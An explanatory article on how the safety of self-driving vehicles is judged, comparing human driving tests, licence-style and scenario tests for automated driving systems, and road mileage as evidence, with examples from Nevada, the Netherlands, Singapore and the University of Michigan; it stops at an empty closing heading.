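# Driving tests, scenario tests and road mileage as evidence that self-driving vehicles are safe

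## Why a self-driving vehicle fits neither the driver's licence nor the vehicle approval

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle whose computers steer, brake, accelerate and choose what to do in traffic while no person watches the road. Companies already run taxi services with such vehicles in American cities including Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. Before such a vehicle carries the public, somebody has to judge whether it drives safely enough. For ordinary traffic, one procedure examines the driver and another deals with the vehicle, but neither fits a self-driving vehicle.

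### One procedure for the driver, another for the vehicle

In the United States, the states license drivers and the federal government regulates vehicles. To get a licence, a new driver must pass a skills test on a closed course, on public roads or on both. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the vehicle standards, which cover crash avoidance, protection in a crash and survival afterwards. They include requirements for components such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and steering columns.

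Much of the work on vehicles is testing parts. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the curtain airbag as an example. Engineers measure how fast it inflates and how much it holds, repeat the measurements over a range of temperatures and impact configurations, and then crash cars in a laboratory. This works because an airbag has one function, and engineers can define the conditions in which it must perform that function and recreate them indoors.

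Countries differ in who confirms that a vehicle meets the standards. The European Union uses type approval, in which a public authority examines and approves a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that the vehicle meets every applicable standard, and NHTSA deals with any defects afterwards through investigations and recalls. The difference is less important for self-driving vehicles, because both systems were developed for hardware, on the assumption that a licensed person would drive.

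The engineer Srikanth Saripalli pointed out in *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test* (2018) that the rules don't fit self-driving cars, because they treat the driver and the car as separate things and a self-driving car is both. A crash test can show that the car's doors hold, but not whether the car will give way to a cyclist.

### What counts as an automated driving system

The part of a self-driving vehicle that drives is called an automated driving system, or ADS. The generally used definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. An ADS is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task for a sustained period. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres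 and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination and stops along the route, which a passenger or dispatcher can do.

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives while the feature is on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human | Automatic emergency braking, blind-spot warning |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The human, with help in either steering or speed | Adaptive cruise control |
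| 2 | Partial driving automation | The human, who supervises help with both steering and speed | Lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The ADS, but a human must take over when it asks | A system for traffic jams on motorways |
| 4 | High driving automation | The ADS, which also copes with its own breakdowns | A driverless taxi confined to one part of a city |
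| 5 | Full driving automation | The ADS, wherever a human could drive | None in service |

The important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. Features up to Level 2 assist the driver, and a human remains responsible for the driving at every moment, however much of the steering the car does. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS. The level describes the feature in use rather than the car, so the same car may be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. It also depends on the role the designers gave the human, whatever the human actually does, so someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver and is negligent. A good record at Level 2 is weak evidence about an ADS because the human supervisor may have prevented some crashes.

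Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when something goes wrong. A Level 3 system asks the human to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system has to deal with the problem without human help. In an example from SAE International, a driverless vehicle in a city centre suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. An assessment of a Level 4 vehicle therefore has to cover how it handles failures as well as how it drives.

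Every ADS below Level 5 is also limited to an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather conditions and times of day for which the developer designed it. An ODD can be narrow. California's permit for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, allowed the system to drive only on highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. It excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* says that a developer that states a level and an ODD "makes a promise to the public". A claim that an ADS is safe means little until readers know which ODD it refers to.

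### What the existing procedures leave out

The American federal standards contain no performance requirements for an ADS. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024), a proposal for a voluntary oversight scheme, explains that a vehicle that meets all the ordinary standards can generally carry an ADS without the agency's approval. In 2020 NHTSA granted a temporary exemption to the maker of a small, slow delivery vehicle with no room for people, waiving requirements for mirrors, the windscreen and the display time of the reversing camera. But a company that fits an ADS to a normal car, with its mirrors and pedals in place, needs no exemption, and most Level 4 fleets so far have kept the manual controls.

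NHTSA has not written a standard for driving because the tests it would need have not been developed. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) divides the work of an automated driving system (ADS) into four functions: sensing the surroundings, recognising what is there (perception), planning a response, and carrying out the plan through the vehicle's controls. A federal standard for any of these would need an objective measure, a minimum score and a test that gives the same result each time. Stopping distance is a suitable measure for a brake, but there was no agreed measure for planning. The agency warned that a premature standard might use the wrong measure, miss what mattered and give an unreliable sense of security. In December 2024, NHTSA wrote that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist".

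In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed both documents as proposals on which the agency was analysing comments. NHTSA's newer proposals, from 2026, deal with gear selection, windscreen wiping and brake controls in vehicles without manual controls. These are useful fixes to the vehicle rules, but they do not address how the vehicle drives.

The states could in principle have filled the gap by testing the ADS as they test a new driver. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) represents the officials who run licensing in the United States and Canada. Its *Safe Testing and Deployment of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems Guidelines* (2022) recommends that states neither approve an ADS nor give it a skills test for now. States would need experts they do not employ, their tests would differ from one another, and a state certificate could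 create a false sense of security. Until the federal government acts, the association prefers that manufacturers certify their own systems, as they do for other equipment.

So state officials were waiting for a federal standard, and the federal agency did not think anyone yet knew how to write one. This leaves American authorities with powers they mostly use after deployment, chiefly mandatory crash reports, investigations and recalls. Authorities in some type-approval countries have written rules for the ADS itself, but they too had to decide what would count as proof of safety.

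### Certifying by behaviour

Most of the evidence offered for the safety of self-driving vehicles is behavioural. Behavioural certification means approving a system on what people observe it to do, without proof about its inner workings. The driving test has always worked this way, since examiners can't inspect how a candidate's brain makes decisions. Engineers can read the software of an automated driving system, but where it relies on machine learning, reading it will often not explain why the system brakes for one shape and not for another.

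Saripalli proposes certifying self-driving cars the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. The agency evaluates whether a drug works and what harm it does, and will approve one even if nobody understands how it works. Similarly, he would put human drivers and the ADS through the same scenarios many times and certify any ADS that does at least as well as the humans.

The comparison gives good reason to think that people can judge a system without understanding how it works, but it is less convincing on how much observation they need. A drug trial can count outcomes that are fairly common among its patients, while fatal crashes are very rare. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas developers update an ADS frequently. The Congressional Research Service notes that the new version may perform differently from the one that produced the safety record.

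There is a further difficulty in the proposal, and it runs through everything that people offer as evidence in this field. Two questions are easy to confuse:

- *Competence*: can the system handle a given situation, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van?
- *Failure rate*: how many crashes, injuries or deaths does the system have per mile, over all the driving it does?

Saripalli's trials would measure competence in the scenarios that someone chose to include. Estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how often each situation arises on real roads, how the system performs in situations nobody included, and whether it fails once in a thousand attempts or once in a million. A system might stop correctly for a child in all of a hundred trials and still be far too dangerous for a fleet that meets that situation daily. Nor does a low average failure rate show competence in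 every scenario. A fleet can have an excellent average over millions of easy miles and still be unable to respond correctly to a police officer whose hand signals contradict the traffic light.

### The human benchmark, and why rare harm is hard to measure

A failure rate needs a point of comparison, usually the human benchmark, which is the rate at which human drivers crash, injure and kill. Kalra and Paddock calculated this benchmark from American figures for 2013. The table compares their numbers with the latest full-year death rate, from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). The figures in the last column come from simple division.

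| Harm | Year | Per 100 million miles | Roughly one in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2013 | 1.09 | 92 million miles |
| Deaths | 2025 (projection) | 1.10 | 91 million miles |
| Reported injuries | 2013 | 77 | 1.3 million miles |
| Reported crashes | 2013 | 190 | 530,000 miles |

The two death rates are nearly the same, but in between the rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 and was still 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but first-quarter rates are usually lower than full-year rates.

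These benchmarks indicate little more than orders of magnitude. People do not report every crash or injury, and Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that would raise the figures to about 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. The death rate covers all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, whose rate is about twenty times the average. It also varies by place. For 2025, NHTSA estimates 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island and 1.59 in New Mexico. An ADS that drives only in one city, or only in good weather, should be compared with the human record in the same conditions, which may be much better or worse than the national one.

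Even a perfect benchmark would leave the harder problem that deaths are very rare per mile driven. Someone who drove 15,000 miles a year would need about six thousand years to cover 92 million miles, the average distance driven per death. Human driving kills tens of thousands of Americans a year only because Americans drive about three trillion miles in that time.

Kalra and Paddock estimate that convincing evidence about deaths takes at least hundreds of millions of miles of driving. From 2009 to 2015 Google's self-driving cars covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes, two of them involving injury and none a death. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would most likely also have killed nobody over that distance, so the absence of deaths is little evidence that the cars were safe. Kalra and Paddock report that researchers who compared Google's record with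 human driving could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths. A safer system is even harder to assess this way, because it fails less often.

One can count minor crashes instead, since they are well over a hundred times as common as deaths. This helps only if minor crashes are related to deaths in the same way for an ADS as for human drivers. The relationship might differ, because drink, speeding and fatigue shape it for human drivers but don't affect an ADS, which may also have faults that no human driver shares.

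Licence-style driving tests and staged scenarios mainly show whether a self-driving vehicle can drive competently, while test mileage, some kinds of simulation and the crash records of deployed fleets help show how often it fails. Developers also assemble safety cases, which are structured arguments that draw on all of this evidence and that outsiders can audit. Investigators' reports on single failures describe what went wrong on the road after testing ended.

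## What the human driving test measures and how well it predicts crashes

The driving test in the United States consists of an eye test, questions about the rules of the road, and a short drive with an examiner. In *Driver License Testing of Young Novice Drivers*, Haire, Williams and colleagues (2011) reviewed all three parts for NHTSA in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. They concluded that the tests were generally easy and differed little from state to state.

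### Eyesight, rules and a short drive

Every state checks eyesight, and most require an acuity of 20/40, the ability to read at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can read at 40. Eighteen states had no requirement for the width of the visual field. The knowledge test had a median of 25 questions about the driver's manual, and a candidate could usually pass with about a fifth of them wrong.

The road test lasted 22 minutes on average, according to state estimates. It typically included left and right turns, a three-point turn and parallel parking. Indiana, Iowa, Texas and Wyoming let candidates skip it if they had completed a driver education course. Twenty minutes of driving in town covers less than ten miles, which is far too little to estimate anyone's crash rate.

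Examiners mostly score the drive by counting errors. Washington State's score sheet lists 120 possible errors in 15 categories, such as backing and right turns, according to the US National Academies' study of licensing exams, *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025). About half the states publish a list of errors that end the test immediately, such as a crash or a traffic violation.

British candidates face a harder test. They may have to make an emergency stop, and they must complete a reversing exercise, answer a question about the car's controls while driving, and drive part of the way without directions from the examiner. A single serious or dangerous fault means failure. Haire and colleagues put the failure rate in Great Britain at 57%, while rates in the American states that supplied figures ranged from 4% in Idaho to about 40% in Maine. Norway's road test takes 55 minutes, and learners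 must first complete stages on night driving, slippery roads and long trips. But Haire and colleagues found no evaluations of whether the newer, tougher tests abroad had made young drivers safer.

### Test results and later crashes

The National Academies conclude that current American exams "are not strong predictors of driving safety". They point out that 97% of teenagers pass within two attempts and that nearly a third of new drivers then crash within a year.

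The 97% figure comes from *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test*, a study by Boufous, Ivers and colleagues of 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 in New South Wales, Australia. All of them already held a provisional licence, so the figure leaves out anyone who never passed. The crash figure is much higher than the one in Ohio's police records, which show 143 crashes per 1,000 new drivers under 25 in their first year. Police records miss many minor crashes, which may explain part of the gap.

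Other evidence supports the conclusion better than those two numbers do. Haire and colleagues divided the rate at which teenagers were involved in fatal crashes by the rate for adults aged 25 to 59 in the same state. Minnesota and West Virginia had the highest test failure rates of the seven states they surveyed, yet the ratio for drivers aged 15 and 16 was among the lowest in West Virginia, at 0.53, and among the highest in Minnesota, at 1.27. They found no sign that the tests affected fatal crashes, though the tests were so similar that a real effect would have been hard to detect. California switched to a longer and more demanding road test in the 1990s, and initial research found no fall in collisions there.

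Records of individual drivers show a small link between road test results and later crashes. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took Ohio's road exam in 2018. Nearly 30% failed the first time. The researchers matched licence records to police crash reports and adjusted for age, neighbourhood income and education, and time spent with a learner's permit. Each extra failed attempt was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months of driving and 8% more over the first year, or about 11 more crashes per 1,000 drivers on a base of 143. The number of errors on the test that the driver finally passed had an even weaker link to crashes.

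These studies can't show what would happen without a test, because candidates who fail do not drive alone. A test can keep dangerous candidates off the road even if its scores barely predict which of those who pass will crash.

The National Academies also ran a trial, with 1,512 teenage learners at seven driving schools in Washington State. A phone app recorded hard braking, hard cornering, hard acceleration, speeding and phone use. The researchers sorted drivers into four risk groups, from about 10 risky events per 100 miles in the lowest to 71 in the highest. They had no crash data, so "high risk" in this study means risky habits. About two-thirds of the recorded trips were supervised practice.

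The researchers had both a detailed exam sheet and app data for 312 of the learners. They trained a statistical model to predict each driver's risk group from the exam items. It placed 94% of drivers correctly in the data used to build it, but only 35.9% of the 64 drivers held back to check it. The National Academies compare that with the 25% expected from guessing at random among four groups. But the groups were not the same size, and 25 of the 64 drivers were in the lowest-risk group, so putting every driver in that group would have been right 39% of the time.

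In a separate analysis, drivers who lost points either for lane control and speed at intersections or for parallel parking and parking on a hill had roughly 30% higher odds of being in a riskier group.

One likely reason the test predicts crashes only weakly is that candidates behave well in front of an examiner. The learners in Washington averaged 114 phone-use events per 100 miles when only the app was recording, and few people pick up a phone during a driving test. The test also misses much of what causes new drivers to crash. The European Road Safety Observatory's *Novice drivers* (2021) lists distraction, poor awareness of risk and weak hazard perception among the main causes. It also notes that new drivers crash more at night, whereas American examiners mostly test in daylight.

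### Testing whether drivers see trouble coming

Hazard perception means noticing a situation that may become dangerous and predicting how it will develop. The evidence that a test predicts crashes is stronger for hazard-perception tests than for the road test. In Queensland, Australia, candidates who fail a separate hazard-perception test may not carry friends or drive after dark for another year. Despite these restrictions, their crash risk during that year is 25% higher than that of candidates who passed, according to *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training and driving test?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV.

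The Washington trial used a simpler test. Learners looked at pictures of curves, intersections and vehicles ahead, and clicked where a hidden hazard might appear or on a clue to one. The researchers assigned some of the seven schools to give hazard training and had learners at the others watch videos about vehicle maintenance. Before training, the hazard-training group answered 39% of the questions correctly and the other group 38%. Afterwards they scored 63% and 40%. Among the 210 learners who had taken a third test by March 2025, the scores were 58% and 43%.

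It is less clear how far this carries over to the road. The National Academies highlight 17 fewer distraction events per 100 miles in the trained group. Phone use rose in both groups, and that number measures how much less it rose among the trained learners. The training did not improve every habit, since speeding fell less among the trained learners than in the other group.

Scores on the questions about vehicles ahead predicted risky driving. Drivers who scored ten percentage points higher had nearly a fifth lower odds of being in the highest-risk group. The result only just reached statistical significance, and scores on curves and intersections did not predict risky driving. The National Academies also acknowledge that the test had no time limit, although a driver on the road has very little time to spot a hazard. They still recommend adding a hazard-perception test and a period of independent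 driving to licensing.

A driving simulator lets examiners stage situations that would be too dangerous on the road. Ohio tried this with a virtual driving assessment, which takes the candidate through common types of serious crash and records braking, steering, speed and collisions. *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (Walshe et al., *Pediatrics*, 2023) covers 16,914 new drivers under 25 who took the assessment on the day they passed the road exam, between July 2017 and December 2019. The researchers followed their police crash records until March 2020.

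Drivers with no issues in the simulator had an estimated risk of a first crash 10% below the average for new drivers, while those with "major issues with dangerous behavior" had a risk 11% above it, according to Medical Xpress' *Virtual driving assessment predicts risk of crashing for newly licensed teen drivers* (2023). The results held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and socioeconomic status.

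The worst group had about 1.2 times the crash risk of the best. That difference is useful for deciding who needs more training, but most drivers in the worst group would probably get through their first year without a reported crash. One of the researchers, Flaura Winston, is an inventor of the assessment and part-owner of the company that supplies it, so an independent replication would be valuable.

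### What the licensing system relies on besides the test

Authorities can accept a weak test partly because they also have other requirements. They set a minimum age for driving without supervision, usually about 16 in Haire and colleagues' review. Most states also require supervised practice, often 50 hours including 10 at night. These hours are hard to enforce. When Connecticut raised its requirement from 20 hours to 40, learners did not report significantly more practice, and over half of those surveyed fell short of 40 hours.

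Professional training has had mixed results. Walshe and colleagues describe a trial in DeKalb County, Georgia, published in 1983. A later reanalysis found that trained drivers had 13.1% fewer crashes over the first six months, but the benefit did not last through the following year or two.

Graduated licensing lifts restrictions on new drivers in stages. A learner's permit lets them drive with an adult. A provisional licence then lets them drive alone, usually with limits on late-night trips and teenage passengers, before they get a full licence. The system is meant to keep new drivers out of the most dangerous conditions while they gain experience.

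Ohio's rules for new drivers make it possible to estimate the effect, because they apply only to people who get their licence before turning 18. These applicants must hold a permit for six months, complete 50 hours of practice and take 8 hours of professional training behind the wheel. Applicants aged 18 or over could skip all of this. The table shows police-reported crashes per 1,000 newly licensed drivers in Walshe and colleagues' data.

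| Age when licensed | Rules for new drivers applied | First 2 months | First 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | Yes | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | No | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | No | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | No | 27.2 | 130.5 |

After adjustment, drivers licensed at 16 had 27% fewer crashes in the first two months than drivers licensed at 18, and 19% fewer over the first year. This is encouraging for the rules, because the youngest drivers might be expected to do worst. But it is an association, and it covers restrictions, practice and training together. The researchers did not know how far anybody drove, and a 16-year-old barred from driving late at night probably drives less. People who wait until 18 may also differ in ways that neighbourhood data do not capture.

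Haire and colleagues compared seven states and found less encouraging results. States with highly rated graduated licensing systems had a lower fatal-crash ratio for drivers aged 15 and 16 (0.76 against 1.06 elsewhere), but when the researchers included 17-year-olds, the ratios were almost the same (1.46 against 1.47).

Once drivers are licensed, authorities rarely test them again and rely on penalties instead. Thirty American jurisdictions add up points for traffic violations and suspend the licence once a driver has too many, and twelve states are stricter with young or novice drivers. Insurers charge risky drivers more, and some now measure speeding and phone use with the same kind of app that the Washington researchers used. None of these studies measured how many crashes the penalties or the premiums prevent.

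### What examiners take for granted

One argument for why a short test is enough for people is that the examiner can assume they already have most of the abilities driving requires. States rarely make this argument. The National Academies found that states justify their testing procedures mainly by custom and by what the public expects of a driving test.

The argument is roughly that the examiner needs to check only what a 16-year-old might lack, which is adequate eyesight, knowledge of the rules and control of the car. She has spent sixteen years looking at the world and moving around in it, so she can tell a child from a mailbox and knows that a child may follow a ball into the road. If she stops for one pedestrian, she will almost certainly stop for another wearing a different coat. She also doesn't want to be hurt, and she will go on learning after the test.

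States check eyesight, though narrowly, and there is some evidence that people keep learning. *Simulator Pre-Screening of Underprepared Drivers Prior to Licensing On-Road Examination* notes that new drivers' crash risk peaks just after licensing. In Washington, 18 short exercises raised learners' scores on a hazard test by more than 20 points. Repetition alone does not explain that gain, since untrained learners also took the test twice and barely improved. But the exercises resembled the test, so part of the gain may be skill at the test itself.

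Other parts look doubtful. Untrained learners scored only 38% at spotting hazards, which suggests that candidates do not all have this ability already. The same learners were distracted by their phones for more than six minutes of every hour they drove, so a wish to stay alive does not reliably make people careful.

The test's central assumption is that a person who copes with one ordinary situation will cope with its many variations. This remains largely untested, though crash records give it some indirect support. Ohio's exam sampled only a handful of situations, yet at least 85% of the state's new drivers had no police-reported crash in their first year. But those drivers also had some mixture of practice, training and restrictions, so it is unclear from the records how much their ordinary abilities contributed. Examiners have had little reason to find out, because every candidate so far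 has been human. Anyone proposing a similar licence for a machine would have to test for those abilities directly.

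## Licence-style tests for self-driving vehicles

American officials first gave a self-driving car a road test in 2012, and the company that built the car chose the route. Later schemes are more demanding. In Singapore a self-driving vehicle must pass a test on a track before it may use public roads, and researchers at the University of Michigan have published a test of hundreds of staged encounters with other road users. Supporters and critics of such tests mostly agree that a vehicle which fails should stay off the road, but they disagree about how strongly a pass shows that a vehicle is safe.

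### Nevada's road test of Google's car

In the test on 1 May 2012, a Toyota Prius drove 22 kilometres (about 14 miles) through Las Vegas. Popular Science's *Nevada Issues a Driver's License to Google's Self-Driving Car* (2012) reported that the car had to drive "flawlessly" on highways, through neighbourhoods and on the Strip.

The driving log and e-mails, which a journalist later obtained under freedom-of-information law, describe an easier test. As Harris reports in *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*, Google chose the route in an area it had already mapped, and Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles agreed to it. Google also set limits on the road and weather conditions. It told the department that its cars did not operate in snow, ice or dense fog, which were all unlikely in Las Vegas in May.

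Two examiners sat in the back: Bruce Breslow, who ran the department, and Nancy Wojcik, who oversaw testing and licensing. Chris Urmson of Google sat in the driver's seat in case anything went wrong. For each situation on their form, the examiners recorded whether the car drove itself, needed some help from Urmson or handed over to him completely.

The car did well in ordinary traffic. It handled four-way stops, stopped for pedestrians and merged smoothly onto a freeway. It also coped with a bicycle weaving in front of it and a pedestrian running across the street. Breslow's main complaint was that the car was perhaps too cautious when approaching some traffic lights.

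But Google's engineers had to take control twice. At a construction site that partly blocked the road, the car kept switching between autonomous and manual modes and then braked to a stop, so Urmson took over. Wojcik also noted that the car needed help with some turns but did not record the circumstances.

The car passed, although a learner whose instructor had to take the wheel would normally fail. After a further drive in Carson City, a committee approved the country's first licence for testing a self-driving vehicle, and the Prius received number plate AU-001 on 4 May. Nevada's decision is easier to defend because the licence was for testing, but for the same reason the pass was not evidence that the car could drive without a person.

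The examiners did not test the car on roundabouts, which Google had described as particularly challenging. The log indicates that they also did not test it at railway crossings or on unpaved roads, or in school zones and shopping centres. Breslow told colleagues that the department couldn't fail an applicant for lacking an ability that the applicant said it did not yet have. This is reasonable for a system with a limited operational design domain (ODD), provided that the licence excludes whatever the examiners did not test. Yet Google also assured Nevada in writing that its cars could operate safely at roundabouts and had coped well with rain, and the state had no other evidence on either point.

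### Sivak and Schoettle's argument for a licence

States test drivers partly because people differ in eyesight, knowledge and skill. Sivak and Schoettle (2015), of the University of Michigan, argue in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* that self-driving vehicles should be tested too, because they will differ with each manufacturer's sensors, maps and software.

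Their other reasons mostly concern the technology of the time. Self-driving cars sensed their surroundings poorly in bad weather, and their makers had not tested them thoroughly in demanding conditions such as snow. Some prototypes occasionally crossed the centre line on curves, even in clear weather. Sivak and Schoettle also mention rare ethical dilemmas, such as having to choose between two crashes that would involve different people.

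Of Sivak and Schoettle's reasons why examiners could not simply reuse the human test for machines, the one about recognising what is in view has held up best. A computer would easily pass the eyesight test but might still fail to recognise a fallen power line or a flooded road. No American state tests this ability, presumably because all human candidates have it. Sivak and Schoettle conclude that a test for machines would have to cover it.

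Sivak and Schoettle also ask whether a self-driving car should pass the test by obeying the law or by breaking it as other drivers do, but they do not answer. Human drivers routinely go a little over the speed limit and roll through stop signs, and a car that joins a fast motorway at exactly the legal speed may be a hazard. Developers had therefore begun to make their cars drive more like people, for example by edging into intersections and crossing double yellow lines.

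Sivak and Schoettle reject graduated licensing for self-driving vehicles, at least in the form that teenagers go through. They say that a vehicle either has the hardware and software for a situation or does not. Graduated licensing assumes that experience in easy conditions prepares a driver for hard ones. A teenager who has driven for months in daylight no longer has to concentrate on steering, so she has more attention to spare when she starts to drive at night. A self-driving vehicle has no such limit on its attention, even in its first mile. At night it needs sensors that work in low light, which daytime driving cannot provide.

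This argument is persuasive for sensors but less so for software. A system may recognise pedestrians in the dark most of the time and still miss too many of them. Developers also train parts of these systems on recorded driving, so miles driven in one condition may improve how a later version performs in another. Sivak and Schoettle acknowledge that machine learning is essential to development. Their practical conclusion still holds, because an examiner would need to see a system drive at night, however much it had gained from driving by day.

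They do accept a restricted licence where the manufacturer itself limits the vehicle's use. For example, if a company was confident in its vehicle except in darkness and snow, the vehicle could be tested in other conditions and receive a provisional licence that excluded those two. After improving the hardware or software, the company could enter the vehicle for the unrestricted test. In current terms, the provisional licence would cover one operational design domain (ODD), and passing another test would extend the licence to a wider one.

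### Licences and permits in Europe and Singapore

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a group that campaigns for safer roads, published *Prioritising the Safety Potential of Automated Driving in Europe* in April 2016. In its announcement, *Automated vehicles need 'driving tests'*, ETSC argued that the European Union should add driving tests to its type-approval rules, partly because a car sold across the Union would have to follow the national road rules of what were then 28 countries. ETSC wanted an independent check that vehicles would operate safely "under all conditions", which is far more than a driving test establishes about a person.

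The Dutch government took up the idea in 2018, when the infrastructure minister, Cora van Nieuwenhuizen, promised a driving licence "Not for the driver – but for the car itself!" The job of designing it fell largely to the RDW, the authority that approves vehicle types in the Netherlands. Feddes (2018), in *What if technology takes over all driving tasks?*, a presentation for the RDW, outlined six stages:

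1. A simulator test, which compares the software with an average human driver in a broad set of traffic situations.
2. Trials with scale models, including attempts to hack the software.
3. A test on a closed track, to check that the maker has integrated the software and hardware properly.
4. An exam of 45 to 60 minutes on public roads, in which the vehicle must handle some situations from a set list.
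5. A licence for a particular ODD.
6. Monitoring on the road, because a software update can change how the vehicle drives.

The simulator test comes first because it is quick. Physical tests follow because, according to Feddes, nobody had yet proved that simulator results were valid. The plan also included admitting vehicles in steps. A vehicle might start on its own track, move on to highways and areas with slow traffic, and only later drive in a city. This resembles graduated licensing, except that the vehicle advances by being licensed for a new ODD, not by gaining experience in the old one.

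By 2020 the RDW had reduced the plan to four stages and dropped the scale models, according to *Self-driving vehicles*, Compact's interview with Feddes and his colleague Gerard Doll. The CBR, the Dutch driving-test agency, was also working on the licence. The motoring site AutoRAI reported that the CBR called it an "S" licence and thought of it as a kind of quality mark. The CBR planned to begin with a very simple vehicle on a fixed route of a few kilometres, according to the news site Pitane Blue.

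In practice, the Netherlands has used temporary exemptions for self-driving vehicles, which are narrower than a licence. According to SWOV, the RDW puts a vehicle through a test procedure and then grants an exemption that covers only one trial.

Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) requires every self-driving vehicle to undergo a safety assessment before it uses the roads, according to LTA's *Autonomous Vehicles*. LTA compares the process to getting a driver's licence. The Traffic Police helped to develop the assessments, which take place at CETRAN, a test centre at Nanyang Technological University. The requirement dates back to at least 2018, when LTA told critics in *Autonomous vehicles must pass safety test before being allowed in trial areas* that vehicles had to pass a safety test before they could enter areas such as the one-north business district.

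The first test covers basic manoeuvres on a 1.8-hectare circuit. *How self-driving vehicles are tested before hitting the road* (Loi, 2025) describes a vehicle that encountered a person on a zebra crossing, a dummy that jaywalked and another standing in the middle of the road. Developers then have to demonstrate the vehicle on a designated route. TechNode Global reported that the transport company ComfortDelGro, for example, received approval for trials on public roads after its shuttles completed the first milestone. CETRAN notes that the rules also allow trials without a safety driver if the developer has reduced the risks sufficiently.

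By January 2022 the centre had tested and approved more than 40 vehicles for Singapore's roads, including taxis, shuttles, buses and road sweepers, according to The Star's *Over 50 driverless vehicles approved for trials on S'pore's roads* (2022). This shows that a state can run such a scheme routinely. To judge how demanding the test is, we would also need to know how many vehicles failed and how the approved ones performed afterwards.

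### Liu's proposal for a national test

The United States has no equivalent. In October 2024 Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for testing self-driving vehicles, called on the federal government to develop a national driving test. Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, reports that under Liu's proposal a vehicle would have to turn left at an intersection without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign, and detect and give way to a small pedestrian crossing the road. The test would cover the traffic situations in which the maker wanted to use the vehicle.

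Liu presented the test as a minimum standard that would keep badly performing vehicles off the road, and acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash. He said that a company ready for large-scale deployment should find it easy, and that cities might resist the company's vehicles less once they had passed. He also pointed out that Europe and China already had basic third-party tests, while the United States relied on companies to certify themselves.

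Liu has some stake in the outcome because he runs Mcity, a mock town where companies and the government test self-driving vehicles. But he and his colleagues have published a detailed test, so others can judge the idea for themselves.

### How the University of Michigan's test works

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tests. The Driver Licensing Test examines how a vehicle responds to situations chosen in advance, while the Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. The researchers designed this version of the Driver Licensing Test for daytime city driving in sunny or cloudy weather, with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour.

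The researchers chose 14 scenarios, such as following a car, entering a roundabout and meeting a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk. These cover 71.5% of crash types in real urban driving, based on crash records from the county around the university. The researchers say the set is not comprehensive and that others can add to it. The records come from ordinary traffic, where people drive nearly all the vehicles, so a self-driving vehicle could pass all 14 scenarios and still crash in ways that human drivers seldom do.

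Each scenario becomes a set of specific cases. In the cut-in scenario, another car moves into the lane ahead of the vehicle under test. The distance between the two vehicles and the difference in their speeds define each case. A case is hard when the gap is short and the other car is much slower.

The researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of driving recordings made on real roads. For every combination of distance and speed difference, they calculated how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision. They compared this with how hard human drivers had braked in the recorded cut-ins, and sorted the cases into five risk levels.

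| Risk level | Braking needed, compared with human drivers in recorded cut-ins | Included in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Among the gentlest 20% | No |
| Low | Between the gentlest 20% and the hardest 10% | Yes |
| Mid | Among the hardest 10%, but not the hardest 1% | Yes |
| High | Among the hardest 1% | Yes |
| Infeasible | Harder than the recorded drivers managed | No |

Finally, they divided the three middle levels into cells, with smaller cells where the risk was higher, and took one case from each. This method gives plenty of hard cases, whereas a random sample of real cut-ins would have consisted mostly of easy ones. The share of test cases that a vehicle passes therefore does not estimate the share of real cut-ins it would survive.

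The vehicle drives each case three times because neither the software nor the test equipment behaves identically every time. A collision in any of the three runs fails the case, one failed case fails the scenario, and one failed scenario fails the whole test.

### What the test found

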